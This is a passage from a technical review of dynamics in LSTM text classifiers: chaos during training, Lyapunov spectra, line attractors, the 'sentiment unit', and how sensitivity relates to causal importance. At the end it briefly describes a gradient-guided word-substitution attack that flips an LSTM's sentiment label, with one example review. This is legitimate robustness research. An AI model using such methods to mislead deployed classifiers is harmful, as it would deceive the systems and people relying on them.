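Wei and colleagues explain the transitions by the growth of the weights. Without regularisation, training enlarges them on the whole, and larger weights strengthen the feedback from one step to the next. They compare this with a map of a single number,

$$k_t = r\,k_{t-1}\,(1 - \tanh k_{t-1}),$$

in which $r$ plays the part of the weights. For $r$ above 1, the map has a positive resting value where $\tanh k = 1 - 1/r$. Differentiating gives a slope of $1 - k(2 - 1/r)$ at that value. Small differences shrink while the slope lies between −1 and 1, which holds up to $r \approx 5.1$. Beyond this point the map alternates between two values, and at $r \approx 9$ it becomes chaotic. Still larger values of $r$ produce further ordered intervals, all of them narrow, such as one near 10.675.

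The LSTM goes through a similar sequence, from one final state to two and then to a scatter. In the simple map, the first approach to chaos takes up the widest range of $r$. If this also holds for the LSTM, training spends the most time near the first boundary and is most likely to find good weights there. Wei and colleagues use this argument to explain why the loss is lowest at epoch 114.

For a network with $N$ dimensions they borrow an approximate criterion from earlier work by two of them. The boundary lies where

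$$\frac{1}{N}\,\|J^{*}\|_F^2 = 1,$$

with $J^{*}$ the Jacobian that the network approaches in the long run and $\|J^{*}\|_F^2$ the sum of its squared entries. The left-hand side is the average factor by which one step multiplies the squared length of a small change in a random direction. Applying the criterion to two, three or five steps at once gives further boundaries, which the growing weights could cross one after another. Wei and colleagues call this explanation plausible and no more, because the dimensions of an LSTM interact in ways that a map of one number cannot reproduce.

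### Other runs, another dataset

Two more runs with different random starting weights had their lowest test loss at epochs 190 and 120, again at the first transition to chaos, which makes a coincidence at epoch 114 unlikely. The later cycles were less clear-cut, because the average distance fell only to about −8 at the end of a cycle instead of −15. Wei and colleagues suggest that the ordered interval may have been short enough to fall between two epochs, or that the network moved from one chaotic attractor to another (an attractor is the set of states that a system ends up in). Jalan and colleagues also state that a drop in the loss can accompany a change between chaotic attractors.

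These allowances make the theory hard to refute. Almost any drop in the loss will fit it if the drop can accompany a visible transition, a transition hidden between two epochs, a change of chaotic attractor, or a change in the first 300 steps. A stricter test would be to save the network many times during an epoch in which the loss drops. If there is a short ordered interval, the exponent must fall below zero at some of these points.

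The cycles also depend on the settings. On Yelp reviews, Wei and colleagues trained ten networks with 60 hidden dimensions at a learning rate of 0.0003, and ten with 100 dimensions at 0.0005. They counted a descent whenever the test loss fell by at least 1 in a single epoch after rising for 20 epochs in a row. The smaller networks stayed mostly in the ordered phase and had no descents. The larger ones were mostly chaotic and had 12 to 18 descents each, averaging 15.8. Settings in between gave mixed results. With plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, the weights moved too slowly for repeated cycles, but when the loss jumped to a new level, the exponent changed sign and kept the new sign.

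The two settings differed much less in accuracy than in stability. Two Yelp runs with the smaller, mostly ordered setting reached 79.3% and 80.0%, and one with the larger, mostly chaotic setting reached 80.7%. The larger hidden state alone could explain this difference. An LSTM can evidently classify reviews about as well without becoming chaotic.

### What this says about wrong labels

Test loss can rise while the number of errors stays the same, because it also depends on how far each score lies from zero. A misclassified review whose score is at a distance $m$ from zero adds $\ln(1 + e^m)$ to the total loss, which is 2.1 for $m = 2$ and 10 for $m = 10$. If 15% of the reviews are misclassified and the network is almost certain about the rest, moving the wrong scores from a distance of 2 to 10 raises the average loss from about 0.3 to 1.5 without changing any predicted label. Something like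 this happened in the experiment, since Wei and colleagues report that the large swings in the loss came without comparable swings in accuracy.

They therefore looked separately at the misclassified reviews, about 75 of the 500. After epoch 495, the loss on these reviews rises together with the average distance in each cycle. The distance then levels off while the loss keeps rising, as expected if the distance has saturated. Between epochs 115 and 495 they found no clear relationship. They compared epochs rather than individual reviews, and did not make the same comparison for the roughly 425 reviews that the network classified correctly. If the noise grew just as much after those reviews, instability would be a property of the network at that epoch and would not distinguish misclassified reviews from correctly classified ones.

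The growing loss is evidence against the obvious explanation that tiny disturbances tipped close decisions the wrong way. A misclassified review with a high loss has a wide margin on the wrong side, so a tiny disturbance is unlikely to have changed its label. That could still have happened if the gain, or how far a disturbance moves the score, grew along with the margin, but Wei and colleagues did not measure it.

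The classifier takes its label from the hidden state after the 500th token, and the noise comes only after that, so nothing in the following 1,100 steps can have made the label wrong. The experiment therefore tests the trained weights from 500 different starting states. It doesn't show whether a small change would have grown while the LSTM was reading the words.

Padding might connect the two situations. If filler follows a 200-word review, the LSTM receives the same vector 300 times before the readout. If the filler's embedding is close to zero, this resembles the run on zero vectors, and the network's behaviour without new words would directly affect the score. This would also explain why a change confined to the first 300 steps could lower the loss at epoch 650. But the explanation only works if the filler comes after the text, and Wei and colleagues don't say where they put it.

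Larger weights could also explain why loss and distance rise together, even if neither affects the other. They can push the hidden states towards their limits, which makes wrong scores more extreme, and they can also make the network chaotic. A sudden change in the weights could then lower both loss and distance. To separate the effects, one would have to change the stability of a trained network while keeping its scores nearly the same, or the other way round.

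If the LSTM misclassifies a review at epoch 700, we can't tell from these results whether small changes grew as it processed the review, how wide the review's margin was, or whether correctly classified reviews of similar length behaved differently. Answering these questions requires Lyapunov exponents for individual inputs, which a later section covers.

### Do trained LSTMs really become chaotic?

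Five years earlier, Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, had come to the opposite conclusion. They trained an LSTM with 300 hidden dimensions for 40 epochs to predict the next word of *Anna Karenina*. Then they generated text by feeding the model's most probable word back as the next input. If the same sequence of words kept coming back, they counted the run as periodic and therefore not chaotic.

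All of the roughly 15,000 runs became periodic. The average period grew from 3 words before training to 27 after ten epochs and 4,018 after forty. When the researchers removed the input and started the network from random hidden states, all runs settled into a single resting state. They concluded that LSTMs can be chaotic with certain weights, some of which they replicated with help from other researchers, but that networks with random or well-trained weights are not chaotic.

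Periodic hidden states produce periodic words, but periodic words can also come from hidden states that are not periodic, because different states can yield the same most probable word. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou acknowledge this and support their conclusion with plots in which the hidden states fall on a small number of points. However, the plots show cycles of 3 to 26 steps, while cycles of several thousand steps were typical after training. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou also never disturbed a hidden state to see whether the difference grew. A network can amplify small changes for hundreds of steps before settling into a periodic cycle, and they would still count it as free of chaos.

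Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, followed pairs of nearby states. Their first example is an LSTM with only two units, whose recurrent weights are whole numbers between −9 and 6 and whose biases are zero. Without input, a difference of $10^{-7}$ between two starting states becomes large after about 50 steps, a growth rate of roughly 0.3 per step. When they started 100,000 copies within $10^{-7}$ of one another, the copies spread over almost the entire attractor, a folded, fractal set, within 200 steps. Bennett (2025), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs of Chaos in the Long Short-Term Memory Model*, has since proved that chaos occurs in one-dimensional LSTMs with zero input, and that the parameters with a positive Lyapunov exponent form a set of positive measure. Chaos in such small LSTMs is therefore not an artefact of rounding errors and does not require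 one exact choice of weights.

Laurent and von Brecht also tested a trained network with 228 hidden dimensions, which predicted words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. When the input was all zero vectors, two states that started within $10^{-7}$ of each other stayed together for a while and then separated, and neither settled into a cycle within 1,600 steps. When the same network was given actual text, two states that started far apart converged after about 70 words. Laurent and von Brecht conclude that the words largely determine the state and that the network loses the memory of its starting state.

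| Study | Task and training | Input during the test | Test for chaos | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Sentiment of film reviews, 1,000 epochs | Zero vectors after a review | Growth of noise, scatter of final states, exponent | Order at first, chaos from epoch 114, later both |
| Vakilipourtakalou and Mou | Next word in a novel, 40 epochs | The network's own words, or none | Repetition of output words | No chaos |
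| Laurent and von Brecht | Next word in the Penn Treebank | Zero vectors, or real text | Distance between two runs | Chaos on zero vectors, convergence on text |

Training length explains part of the contradiction. During the first 50 epochs, Wei and colleagues' network settled into a single resting state when it had no input, as Vakilipourtakalou and Mou's did up to epoch 40. The comparison is rough because an epoch of 35,000 padded reviews contains about 55 times as many tokens as an epoch of the novel, but a language model learns from its error at every word, while a review classifier receives only one label per text.

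The task doesn't explain the remaining difference in results, because Laurent and von Brecht also trained a language model, and theirs was chaotic without input. The two language models differed in corpus, size and training procedure, and neither study applied both tests to one network, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Still, the claim that well-trained LSTMs are never chaotic is too broad.

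For classification, the convergence on real text matters more than this dispute. A classifier reads a fixed text, so the same words keep driving its state after a disturbance, unlike in a network that writes its own next word or runs on zero vectors. If the sentiment LSTM behaves like the one in the Penn Treebank test, a change in the state would disappear after about 70 words, even at an epoch that Wei and colleagues count as chaotic. The evidence is thin, since Laurent and von Brecht plotted a single hidden dimension for one pair of runs. Even with convergence, a change in the last few words could still alter the label because it has no time to fade.

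### The forget gate and the rate of growth

In the previous section's one-unit cell, the forget gate set how much of a change survives on the direct path. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) examined the forget gate's effect in LSTMs with 200 units and random, untrained weights. They calculated the full Lyapunov spectrum, which has one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction of change. Each unit has both a hidden state and a cell state, so the spectrum has 400 exponents.

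They varied the forget gate's bias, the constant $b_f$ inside its sigmoid. If the other contributions to the gate are zero, a bias of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and the direct path alone has an exponent of $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. A bias of 3 opens the gate to 0.95, which gives an exponent of −0.05, and a bias of 5 gives −0.007. A gate that is almost fully open also reacts less to changes in the hidden state. Both effects appeared in the simulations as the bias grew. The largest exponent fell, so the fastest growth slowed, while many of the other exponents rose towards zero.

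A weakly chaotic LSTM can therefore still have many directions in which a change hardly fades. Engelken and colleagues measure this with the dimension of the attractor, which is roughly the number of exponents it takes, adding from the largest down, for the sum to reach zero. If the largest is 0.10 and the next is −0.40, a quarter of the second exponent cancels the first, so the dimension is 1.25. If an exponent of 0.05 is followed by five of −0.01, the dimension is at least 6, although the fastest growth is half as fast. In the random LSTMs, the dimension rose with the forget-gate bias even as the largest exponent fell.

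A text classifier with a lower largest exponent may therefore still retain disturbances for a long time. A change to an early word may reach the readout at nearly its original size. Engelken and colleagues also drove their LSTMs with random noise and found less chaos, which agrees with the convergence on real text. They leave open how far results for random weights and very long runs apply to trained networks that read finite texts.

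### Lyapunov spectra as a guide to accuracy

If the best epoch lies at the edge of chaos, it might be possible to spot a good network by an exponent near zero, before testing it. Vogt and colleagues (2020) found such a relationship in 60 LSTMs with 512 hidden dimensions, trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. They varied the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). Measured on actual text, the largest exponent was closer to zero in networks with lower validation loss. In a second task, predicting body movements from motion-capture data, the mean of the exponents was a better indicator of performance than the largest exponent.

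They suggest that a slowly fading direction lets gradients travel further back through the text, so the network can learn longer dependencies. In Wei and colleagues' account, training instead has more opportunity to explore near the first transition. The two results are also less similar than they look, because one group measured the exponent on text and the other on zero vectors. The 2020 exponents may still rank networks correctly, but because they omit the direct path, a value near zero doesn't establish that a network is close to chaos.

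In a later paper, *Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance*, Vogt, Zheng and Shlizerman (2022) tested how well the spectrum separates good networks from bad ones. They trained 1,200 LSTMs with 64 to 512 hidden dimensions to predict characters, and called a network good if its loss was below the median. They then tried to recover this division from the spectrum, using simple statistics and an autoencoder. The autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses the spectrum into a few numbers and learns to predict the loss from them. Labelling half of the networks good at random would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

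| Task | Largest exponent | Mean exponent | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character prediction, LSTMs only | 0.859 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Handwritten digits, eight kinds of recurrent network | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.859 |
| Reproducing a wave signal, plain recurrent networks | 0.504 | 0.705 | 0.724 |

For LSTMs that predict characters, the largest exponent alone does almost as well as the autoencoder. In the other two tasks it is hardly better than guessing, so closeness to the edge of chaos is not a sign of a good network in every task. None of the three tasks is text classification. The spectrum is also averaged over input sequences, so it can help to choose between networks but can't distinguish the texts a network misclassifies from those it classifies correctly.

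The autoencoder could also use the spectra of untrained networks to predict which would end up good at the digits task, with an F1 score of 0.85. Predictions from the training loss scored 0.35 after a tenth of the epochs and reached a similar level, 0.86, only after half. The autoencoder may have done well partly by recognising the type of network, since none of the plain recurrent networks became good at this task. Predictions from the largest exponent before training scored 0.72, not much more than the 0.67 from calling every network good when half of them are.

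## Which hidden dimensions keep or amplify a change

A Lyapunov spectrum gives growth rates for different directions of change, but it doesn't show which hidden dimensions make up each direction. In an LSTM, one dimension can hold a change for hundreds of words while another loses it within two. This difference comes from forget gates near 1, units in the steep part of $\tanh$, and coupling that carries a change from one dimension into another.

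### Slow gates and steep units

On the direct path through the memory, a constant forget gate $f$ reduces a change to 37% of its size after $1/|\ln f|$ steps. This time constant is 1.4 steps for a gate of 0.5, 9.5 steps for 0.9 and 99.5 steps for 0.99. Each dimension has its own gate, so a single network can have all three time constants.

*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) calculates how many slow directions an LSTM with random weights has by counting eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a change along a particular direction, called an eigenvector. As the forget gate's recurrent weights grow, every gate approaches 0 or 1. In the limit, a quarter of the eigenvalues are exactly 1 and at least half are 0. An LSTM with 60 hidden dimensions has 120 eigenvalues, so a change would persist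 along 30 directions and disappear quickly along 60 or more. When Engelken and colleagues raised the forget gate's bias instead, the first half of the Lyapunov exponents moved towards zero, which amounts to one slow direction for each cell state.

The slope of $\tanh$ also differs between units. In a saturated unit, most of a change in the cell state doesn't show in the hidden state, but it can reappear later. Suppose a unit has a cell state of 2 and a forget gate of 0.99, and its cell state changes by 0.1. Ten words later, a change of 0.09 remains in the cell state but barely affects the hidden state. If the next word brings the cell state back to about 0, nearly all of the remaining change shows. A unit that looks insensitive in the middle of a review may therefore still be storing the change.

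### Growth through coupling

Even if every dimension forgets, a change can grow for a while when one dimension feeds into another. A Jacobian with two dimensions is enough to show this:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^n = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^n & 2n \times 0.9^{\,n-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^n \end{pmatrix}.$$

At each step both dimensions keep 90% of their own change, and dimension 2 also adds twice its change to dimension 1. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every change fades in the end. A change of size 1 in dimension 2 nevertheless develops like this:

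| Steps | Change in dimension 1 | Change in dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 7.75 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 5.40 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The change can cross over at any of the $n$ steps, and it decays during the other $n-1$. The growing number of possible crossings outweighs the decay at first, but not after the tenth step. A change that starts in dimension 1 shrinks steadily, to 0.35 after ten steps. For a change that starts in dimension 2, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is 0.20 over ten steps, but over very long runs it approaches −0.105, the logarithm of 0.9.

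Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) explains the behaviour with the Schur decomposition, which rotates the coordinates until the matrix is triangular. The eigenvalues are then on the diagonal, and the other nonzero entries are one-way couplings. $A$ already has this form. A normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues behave alike in the long run but can differ greatly over the first steps. *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) uses the same decomposition to separate amplification by slowing, which comes from the eigenvalues, from amplification by one-way coupling. In an LSTM, forget gates near 1 cause the first kind, and entries of the recurrent matrices that link different units can cause the second.

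Training seems to produce this kind of coupling. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) reports that networks without gates became non-normal in every successful training run, although they started from orthogonal recurrent matrices, which are normal. Their connections were stronger in one direction along a hidden chain of units. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) also reports non-normal matrices after training. Neither result is about LSTMs, but the one-unit LSTM cell from earlier has a non-normal Jacobian too. At a cell state of 0, the Jacobian's only non-zero eigenvalue is 1.26, yet one step can multiply the size of a suitable change in the pair of states by 1.325.

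Checking the eigenvalues one step at a time can miss growth over a text, because each word produces a different Jacobian. Suppose one word gives $A$ and the next gives its transpose, which feeds dimension 1 into dimension 2. Each matrix has the eigenvalue 0.9, but their product has an eigenvalue of 5.5. If the two words kept alternating, a small change would grow by a factor of 5.5 every two words until the linear approximation failed.

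### Directions that do not coincide with units

The singular value decomposition finds the directions of greatest growth over a whole stretch of text. Multiply the Jacobians of the stretch into one matrix $\Phi$ and write it as

$$\Phi = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$ are orthogonal directions at the start of the stretch. A change along $v_i$ arrives at the end along the left singular vector $u_i$, multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A change along $v_1$, which has the largest singular value, therefore has the highest gain. For ten steps of $A$, the largest singular value is 7.76, with $v_1 = (0.04, 1.00)$ and $u_1 = (1.00, 0.04)$. The most amplified change starts almost entirely in dimension 2 and ends almost entirely in dimension 1, so an experimenter who looked only at the end would mistake dimension 1 for the source.

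Neuroscientists often use a different test for transient growth. According to *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018), activity in a stable network can grow temporarily exactly when the symmetric part of its connectivity matrix has an eigenvalue above 1. This test is for continuous-time networks, so it can miss growth in an LSTM, which updates in discrete steps. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has 1.5 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is 0.75, below the threshold, but the matrix multiplies a change in dimension 2 by 1.5 in a single step.

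In $A$, the sensitive directions almost coincide with the two dimensions, but only because of the choice of coordinates. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the same eigenvalues and singular values. Now a change of 1 in either unit alone grows to between 5 and 6 in ten steps, so the units look about equally sensitive. But if both units change by the same amount in the same direction, the change shrinks to 0.35 of its size. If they change by the same amount in opposite directions, it grows 7.76 times. What matters is the difference between the two units, and no test of one unit at a time would reveal this.

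Whether the growth affects the label depends on the readout. In $B$, the amplified change is nearly equal in both units. A readout that adds the units keeps all of the growth, while one that subtracts one unit from the other cancels almost all of it, and its score moves by only 0.35 times the original difference between the units.

### A line of resting states in sentiment classifiers

In a trained classifier, the direction that matters most for the label may be one along which changes neither grow nor fade. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analysed LSTMs and three other kinds of recurrent network, which they trained on Yelp reviews, IMDb and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Their main example is an LSTM that classified 95.05%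 of the Yelp test reviews correctly. Across 1,000 reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its hidden state. Before training, the variation was spread over many more directions.

They then looked for fixed points, states that do not change when the network takes a step without input. To find them, they minimised

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|h - F(h, 0)\|^2,$$

where $F$ is one step of the network and $N$ the number of dimensions. The search adjusts the state $h$ and leaves the weights alone. They started it many times from states that the network had visited on actual reviews, and accepted every result with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. This gave about 500 points. The threshold allows a typical dimension to move by 0.0001 per step, so over an average Yelp review of 175 words a "fixed" point could still drift by almost 0.02.

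The points lay along a curve that ran in the direction of the readout weights, from negative to positive. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from a state it had already visited and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. They call this curve an approximate line attractor.

It is easy to see why a change along the line persists. If two neighbouring points are both fixed, a step leaves both where they are, and the difference between them stays the same. The Jacobian must therefore have an eigenvalue of about 1 in the direction of the line. In the other directions, the eigenvalues are smaller and the state falls back to the line, though not necessarily to the point it came from. To first order, a word $x$ that the network reads $k$ steps before the end changes the final state by

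$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a \,\big(\ell_a^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x\big).$$

Here $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate effect on the hidden state, and $\lambda_a$ is an eigenvalue. The right eigenvector $r_a$ gives direction $a$, and the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the effect enters that direction. In a non-normal matrix, the two vectors can point in quite different directions.

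The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two about 100, and the rest less. Over 175 words, a change keeps 84% of its size along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At all the fixed points, positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the line, while neutral words hardly moved it. So the network roughly counts positive and negative words. If an editor swaps one neutral word for another, most of the effect should fade before the readout. If the editor swaps "good" for "bad", the state moves along the line and the change lasts to the end, with a gain of only about 1. Nearly all of that change reaches the score because the readout uses the same direction.

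Wei and colleagues' network can't have had such a slow line during its first 50 epochs of training. It reached the same final state for nearly all reviews after 1,100 steps without words, whereas a time constant of 1,000 steps would have preserved a third of the differences between their states.

The linear description is good for one step, with an error of about 10%, but the errors add up over many steps. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced an LSTM with its linearised version, the linearised version classified much worse. A linear model they trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the errors come from the approximation, not from a need for non-linear computation.

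Counting words also can't account for how negation changes meaning, as in "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that gated networks have another mechanism for negation, because they were a few percentage points more accurate than a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. Their results support this argument only for Yelp, where the gated networks reached 95% to 96% accuracy and the bag of words 93.4%. On IMDb, the bag of words beat all the recurrent networks.

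*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies negation with an artificial task, in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. A GRU, a gated network with a single state vector, again developed a line attractor. It also had directions along which changes faded quickly, which the paper links to the two modifiers. A short-lived change can therefore have a lasting effect, because by the time the trace of "not" has faded, the words it affected have already moved the state along the line. The sum above doesn't capture this, because it adds up the words' effects separately.

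*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarises the general rule that the resting states for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. With more classes, a persistent change can therefore move the state in more directions.

### The sentiment unit

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the activity of individual units hard to interpret, although the line was clear. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) found sentiment concentrated in a single unit. The researchers trained a multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights depend on the current input, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It had 4,096 units and learned only to predict the next byte of text, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a simple classifier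 to its final cell states.

A threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of the IMDb test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit contains almost all the sentiment information in the network. When they fixed its value at 1, the model generated mostly positive reviews. At −1 it generated mostly negative ones, although some of these contained positive sentences. This shows that the unit affects the text the model generates, but not that a classifier needs the unit.

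Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this with the same network. They trained classifiers with and without the unit on four datasets, two of which appear here:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |

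Deleting the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on IMDb and did not lower it on the Treebank. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for the Treebank, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. The comparison favors the random units, because those classifiers have 100 adjustable weights instead of one, but it is still strong evidence against the idea that one unit holds nearly all the sentiment information.

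Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs but not from the LSTM, so it remained active while the network processed the review. Other units may contain sentiment at the end of the review only because the sentiment unit passed it to them. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the classifier after each deletion, which tests whether the information is available elsewhere. Testing whether the original classifier relied on the unit would require deleting it while keeping the other weights unchanged.

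In another experiment they added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of the test texts. They compared a classifier that uses the final cell state with one that uses the average of the cell states over the whole text.

| Test texts | Final state | Average of all states |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank, unchanged | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| Treebank, one positive word added | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| Treebank, one negative word added | 72.16% | 89.02% |
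| IMDb, unchanged | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDb, one positive word added | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDb, ten positive words added | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| IMDb, ten negative words added | 53.17% | 92.68% |

Since half of the IMDb reviews are positive, an accuracy of 50.30% means the classifier labeled nearly all of them positive. The average of the hidden states is much more robust, because a word at the end affects only the last few states.

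Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the final state depends too strongly on the end of the text. That is plausible, and Radford and colleagues suspected that their model concentrates on the last few sentences of a long review. A byte-level model takes five or six steps for each word, so information from early words has to persist through many more steps than in a word-level LSTM. But the test doesn't separate the position of the added word from its content. On a perfect line attractor, "Wonderful" would move the final state by the same amount wherever it appeared, and in a short sentence that might outweigh everything else. Adding the same words at the beginning would show whether their position matters.

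### Activity in small and large networks

In their avalanche study, Ren and Feng counted a hidden dimension as active when its distance from its average over the review exceeded a threshold, which they set between 1 and 2 standard deviations. The size of an avalanche is the total number of active dimensions over all its steps. In LSTMs with 8 hidden dimensions, close to the best epoch, avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a cutoff, as they would in a system near a critical point. In networks with 16 to 128 dimensions, avalanche sizes did not follow a power law, either early in training or at the best epoch. Even in the 8-dimension networks, the exponent of the power law changed considerably with the threshold, which weakens the case for a true critical point.

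Ren and Feng estimated how many active dimensions each active dimension leads to by fitting an exponential decline to the correlation between activity at different steps, over delays of up to ten steps. At the value of about 0.9 for the smallest networks, about a third of the correlation is left after ten steps. They left out at most four of the 28 networks of each size, because of numerical failures or because all dimensions kept flipping between two states.

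These figures describe the network's ordinary activity while it reads unaltered reviews. Ren and Feng never changed a state or a word, so they did not measure a gain. Activity at one step can resemble activity at the next because one dimension affects another, but also because the words are similar. In an LSTM with no recurrent weights and all forget gates at 0, a change in the state would vanish at the next step, yet activity would still be correlated from word to word during a long passage of strong language. Ren and Feng include the input in their model as a separate term, but that doesn't remove correlations within the text. A direct test would change one dimension slightly in a copy of the network and count how many additional dimensions become active at the next step.

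Ren and Feng's results also fit poorly with those of Wei and colleagues, a group that included Feng. Wei and colleagues' 60-dimensional network was at the transition to chaos at its best epoch, whereas activity in Ren and Feng's networks with 48 and 64 dimensions died out clearly faster than at a critical point. However, one group measured the network running without words and the other measured it while it read. Ren and Feng also used regularisation, which keeps the weights smaller.

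Ren and Feng propose that activity dies out at a different rate in each review to explain correlations over longer delays. If they are right, an average over reviews hides differences that could affect individual labels. They inferred these rates from averaged correlations rather than measuring them in each review.

### Sensitive and causally important dimensions

A dimension is sensitive if a perturbation changes it a great deal, and causally important if restoring or removing it changes the outcome. The matrix $A$ shows that a less sensitive dimension can be more important. If dimension 2 starts with a change of 1, then after two steps dimension 1 has changed by 3.6 and dimension 2 by only 0.81. If the readout uses dimension 1 after ten steps, resetting dimension 1 to its undisturbed value at step two removes 20% of the final change. Resetting dimension 2 instead removes 80%, because its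 change would otherwise keep feeding into dimension 1 over the remaining eight steps.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured importance by setting one dimension to zero. If $S$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $S_{\neg d}$ the same quantity without dimension $d$, their scores correspond to the average of

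$$\frac{S_{\neg d} - S}{S}.$$

The printed formula has the opposite sign from the scores in their tables. They erased dimensions of word vectors and hidden units in feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence, on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. With one set of word vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, dimension 26 took over. With both removed, part-of-speech accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 91.2% originally. Only word frequency prediction became clearly worse, with an error 18% higher, and both dimensions are correlated with frequency. A dimension can therefore be very important to one trained model even though another model can do the task without it. In the higher layers, importance was spread more evenly over the units.

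For LSTMs, Li and colleagues erased words instead of dimensions. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes, erasing "greatest" scored an average of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a recurrent network without gates. The most sensitive model was also the most accurate, at 52.6% compared with 50.1% and 45.3%. Part of the difference in scores may come from the formula, which divides by a small number when the original probability is high. A drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 scores 5.6, while one from 0.6 to 0.2 scores only 2.2. Still, a sentiment classifier's output should change when someone deletes "greatest", so high sensitivity to a word isn't a fault in itself. Some erasures even improved the result, as when the LSTMs did better on the positive sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without the word "bonehead".

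Researchers can test couplings in the same way. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) describes a procedure that sets blocks of one-way couplings in the Schur form to zero in trained $\tanh$ networks without gates. If the removed block is large but the output hardly changes, its couplings are probably unimportant for the task. A strong coupling like the 2 in $A$ may therefore amplify changes that the readout never uses.

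The most direct comparison of sensitivity and causal importance comes from large language models. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) altered questions with typing errors, wrong capitals, homophones and similar noise, and measured how far the noise moved the hidden states in each layer. They then copied the clean state of one layer into the noisy run and counted how many of the lost correct answers came back. In the two models where this copying worked reliably, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring the clean state tended to help least in the layers that had changed most (rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). However, neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent data points. Position may also explain part of the pattern, since a state restored in an early layer benefits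 all the layers after it.

In the same study, larger changes in hidden states did not always come with more errors. With three further kinds of typing noise, the final hidden states of Llama-3-8B moved more than four times as far as those of Phi-3.5, but Llama-3-8B kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60% to 72%.

Labiosa and colleagues tested only transformers, from the Phi, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and compared whole layers rather than individual dimensions. In an equivalent experiment on an LSTM, researchers would run the model on a review and on an altered version of it. At a chosen word, they would copy the value of one hidden dimension, or of one direction, from the original run into the altered one, then check whether the original label returns.

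## Film reviews altered to change an LSTM's verdict

Anyone who has an LSTM's weights can calculate which changes to a review would reverse its label. Most of this work dates from 2016 to 2022, when LSTMs were still commonly used for text classification. An early example, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), attacked an LSTM that averages its outputs over the whole review before the readout. The attack takes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to a word's embedding, swaps in the dictionary word that best matches the direction in which the score falls, and repeats this with other words until the label changes. The review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" was classified as positive after "Excellent" replaced "I".

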